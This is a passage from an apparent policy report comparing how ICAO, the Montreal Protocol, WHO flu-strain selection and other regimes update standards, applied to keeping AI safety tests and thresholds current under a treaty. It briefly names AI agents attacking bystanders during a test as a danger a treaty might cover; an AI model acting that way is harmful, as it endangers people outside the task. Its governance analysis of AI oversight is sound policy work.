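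States also have reason to keep their differences small because other countries can refuse their aircraft. The US aviation authority checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and can restrict airlines from countries that fall short. An AI model is harder to refuse when people can reach it over the internet. Filed differences would still work well for AI reporting rules or protocols, since readers could allow for a difference such as one country's institute always using a smaller token budget. But a country that filed a difference on a threshold would usually be refusing to apply it.

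ICAO can move faster when it changes a detailed manual instead of an annex. In January 2025 a fire destroyed an Air Busan airliner in South Korea, and investigators suspected a power bank. South Korea tightened its rules within about a month. ICAO's global limit of two power banks per passenger took effect on 27 March 2026, according to ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation*, apparently the day the Council approved it. A panel on dangerous goods had proposed the change and a commission of technical experts had revised it, Passenger Terminal Today reports. ICAO issued the limit as an addendum to the existing manual, according to IATA's *Guidance to operators power banks*, so it did not have to wait for the next edition.

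By contrast, ICAO members needed almost ten years to add four seats to the Council, because that required amending the Chicago Convention itself. They signed the amendment in October 2016, and the last ratification it needed came in June 2026 from Ecuador (ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026)), the 128th state to ratify (Centre for Aviation's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026)).

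### Ozone: a double majority can bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties meet every year and can "adjust" how quickly countries must phase out a chemical that the treaty already covers. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

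In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved the phase-out date for one group of refrigerants in developing countries from 2040 to 2030. The adjustment took effect eight months later, in May 2008. Adding a group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, another group of refrigerants, in October 2016, but that amendment did not take effect until January 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

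A standing panel of technical experts, many from industry, advises the parties on which substitutes work and what they cost. The experts have no vote, but their reports let negotiators concentrate on dates instead of arguing about whether a substitute exists. An AI treaty could use testing institutes in the same way. It could list the dangers it covers and let members adjust the threshold for each by double majority.

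One difficulty is that adding a new danger, such as AI agents attacking bystanders during a test, would require a full amendment unless the original list was broad enough to cover it. Another is that chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so some of them gained from stricter limits, whereas an AI developer whose model crosses a threshold usually has nothing to sell in its place.

### Influenza: experts choose, and states decide what to do with the advice

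Influenza viruses keep changing, so a vaccine goes out of date much as an AI test does. About 150 national laboratories collect samples throughout the year, and a few specialised centres analyse them for WHO. WHO's advisers, who must declare any conflicts of interest, recommend strains each February for the northern hemisphere's next winter and each September for the southern hemisphere's. National regulators decide which vaccines to license, but they usually follow the advice.

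The advisers can delay part of a decision when the evidence is unclear. In February 2019 they recommended all but one of the strains, and waited until 21 March to choose the last one because that type of virus was changing quickly.

The flu vaccine can be a poor match even when the advisers decide quickly, because manufacturers need about six months to produce it and the viruses can change in that time. After the February 2014 meeting, a different variant of one strain spread, and the vaccine reduced vaccinated people's risk of flu by only about a fifth in the United States that winter. The advisers can also be slow to drop an old component. Laboratories had no confirmed detections of one influenza B lineage after March 2020, but the advisers did not recommend leaving it out until September 2023.

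WHO's selection of vaccine strains is the best precedent for AI test content, but there are important differences. Governments share virus samples because they all want a vaccine that works, and a change of strain seldom favours one company. A harder AI test, by contrast, could delay one developer's release without affecting a rival's. WHO can also publish the chosen strains, whereas an AI panel would have to keep most of its tasks secret.

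### How the procedures compare

The table applies the earlier formula for the share of time a standard is informative. The delay runs from when the text's content is settled to the day it applies. The interval is the shortest the normal calendar or rules allow, and actual changes can be less frequent. For instance, parties to the Montreal Protocol could adjust it every year but have done so only a handful of times.

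| Procedure | Delay (months) | Interval (months) | Share if useful for 9 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza strains | 1 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ITU, fast approval | 2 | 24 | 29% | 42% | 92% | 100% |
| WIPO patent classification | 7 | 12 | 17% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Ozone adjustment | 8 | 12 | 8% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| ICAO | 17 | 12 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 100% |
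| IMO, tacit acceptance | 19 | 48 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 85% |
| Codex, uncontroversial limit | 20 | 12 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The choice of procedure hardly matters for a standard that stays useful for five years. If a standard stays useful for only nine months, the influenza procedure is the only one that keeps it informative more than a third of the time. If the useful life fell to three months, the standard would be informative 33% of the time under the influenza procedure, 4% under the ITU's and never under the others.

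Some of these numbers are shaky. The ICAO delay comes from the meteorological change, which was not very urgent. Counting only the eight months between Council adoption and application would raise ICAO's share at 12 months from zero to 33%. The influenza row covers only the recommendation. Adding the about seven months until people receive the vaccine, and counting one change a year in each hemisphere, would lower the share at nine months to 17%. AI tests avoid that production delay because testers build them before approval.

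### What the main AI proposals say about updating

Most proposals for international AI institutions cover membership in more detail than amendment procedures. Under a 2023 proposal, an International AI Organisation would certify jurisdictions, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. Countries could refuse AI products whose supply chains included an uncertified jurisdiction. The organisation would write standards with national regulators, who would remain responsible for their own companies. The proposal describes rapid updating as essential but leaves open how the organisation would be governed. One option is to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries.

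Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write standards: like-minded governments with AI safety institutes, those governments plus China, and the broad membership of the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Fort expects the first group to be fast and expert but to have little legitimacy outside the group. The ISO and IEC committee has the most legitimacy but is slow. It typically revises standards every five years, though it can start a revision sooner.

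The Network's record partly supports Fort's view of the first group, since its members quickly agreed on their testing guide. But the guide leaves out thresholds, which Fort thinks this group is best suited to setting. A threshold agreed without China would not cover many of the strongest open-weight models.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagines an International AI Agency growing out of the same network. The agency would harmonise and monitor national rules, and only compliant countries could import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

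*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes the clearest delegation to experts, in a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Unlike a test result, this threshold determines which models to examine. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would also judge whether a model's risk was unacceptable, in which case states would have to pause its development. The treaty's listed provisions include no procedure for settling disagreements between institutes, which could easily arise between an American and a Chinese institute.

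Scholefield and colleagues also show that other proposals differ widely. Their computing thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Miotti and Wasil propose thresholds that states would review in Geneva at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler think revisions may be needed every couple of months.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favours a platform centred on the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly. Its contributors include academics in China and Europe and staff of Chinese developers such as Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. The paper recommends regular reviews of safety standards but does not set an interval.

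| Proposal | Who would decide | How updating would work |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Organisation | A new body working with national regulators | Rapidly, through national regulators |
| Fort's three groups | Like-minded institutes, those institutes with China, or ISO and IEC members | Fast, medium or slow |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing | Institutes revise the computing threshold |
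| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | States | Review at least once a year |
| World Internet Conference | A UN platform | Periodic reviews |

None of these rules directly covers a test that has just stopped working. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest, because institutes that run their own audits could presumably change their tests without states' approval.

### One saturated test, replaced in two ways

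Suppose a treaty standard includes a simulated network like Zero Energy, and on 13 November 2026 a testing institute finds that the newest models beat it in every run. Its replacement takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and stays useful for nine months after that.

Under a Codex-style procedure, the institute reports the problem to its government, which proposes new work. The assembly approves the work at its annual session in July 2027. Experts finish the new network in December, and a committee of states comments on it before sending it to the assembly. If this takes about as long as the uncontroversial ivermectin limits did, members adopt the network in July 2029.

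Under delegated revision, members agree in advance when to retire a test and who may replace it. A second certified institute reads the logs to rule out a setup error, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy. A panel of experts without ties to developers then retires the test for the strongest models and orders a replacement. Two institutes try the new network on several models before the panel approves it. The secretariat checks for conflicts of interest and tells members what has changed, without showing them the tasks.

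| Stage | Codex-style adoption | Delegated revision |
|---|---|---|
| Institute finds the problem | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Work on a replacement starts | July 2027 | December 2026 |
| New network is ready | December 2027 | May 2027 |
| Approval | July 2029, by states | June 2027, by the panel |
| Useful life left | None | About 8 months |

The Codex-style replacement would be ten months out of date when members adopted it. If the committee managed to send it to the July 2028 session, it would have two months left before it went out of date. Even the delegated route would leave about seven months without a working test. Building the network would take five of those months, so the panel would need to start on the next network before the current one failed.

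Keeping a finished network in reserve would shorten the gap, but models would keep improving while it sat unused. A network completed in August 2026 and first used in January 2027 would have only about four months left.

The treaty would also need a rule for the period between a model beating the last working test and a better test replacing it. It could presume that the model has crossed the threshold until the new test shows otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to help build the replacement quickly. They would also object that the rule penalised them for the testers' delay, and that objection would be reasonable for a network as limited as Zero Energy.

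### Does fast delegation cost too much consent?

Governments might reasonably object that a small panel would be making decisions they never approved. Most of its members would probably come from the few countries with strong testing institutes. The seemingly technical choice of a test can also be political. If the panel replaced an undefended network with a defended one, a model that had been failing could pass even though the written threshold hadn't changed.

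The objection also has legal force. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that the Montreal Protocol parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional problems about giving lawmaking power to an international body. An AI panel's choices could face the same challenge if they automatically decided whether an American company could release a model.

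One reply is that states consent to the delegated power when they join, as they did with tacit acceptance at IMO. This is persuasive if the treaty keeps that power narrow, for example by letting the panel only replace tasks that measure an ability already listed, but much weaker if the panel can add new abilities or move the threshold. The ozone procedure would be slower for those decisions but would give both groups of states a say.

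Defenders can also point out that states may object, but silence may only mean, as at Codex, that a government has nobody to assess the proposal. The 74 replies to ICAO's consultation came from well under half its members. An AI secretariat could help by publishing the panel's reasons and any dissent in plain language, and by paying for independent advice for members without an institute.

Delay also weakens legitimacy. If a test that every member approved stops working, its results reassure the public but mean little. Members could let the panel's replacement apply immediately and keep the right to reverse it by majority vote within 60 days. The old test would not return for models that had already beaten it, so a government that disliked the new test would have to argue for a better one.
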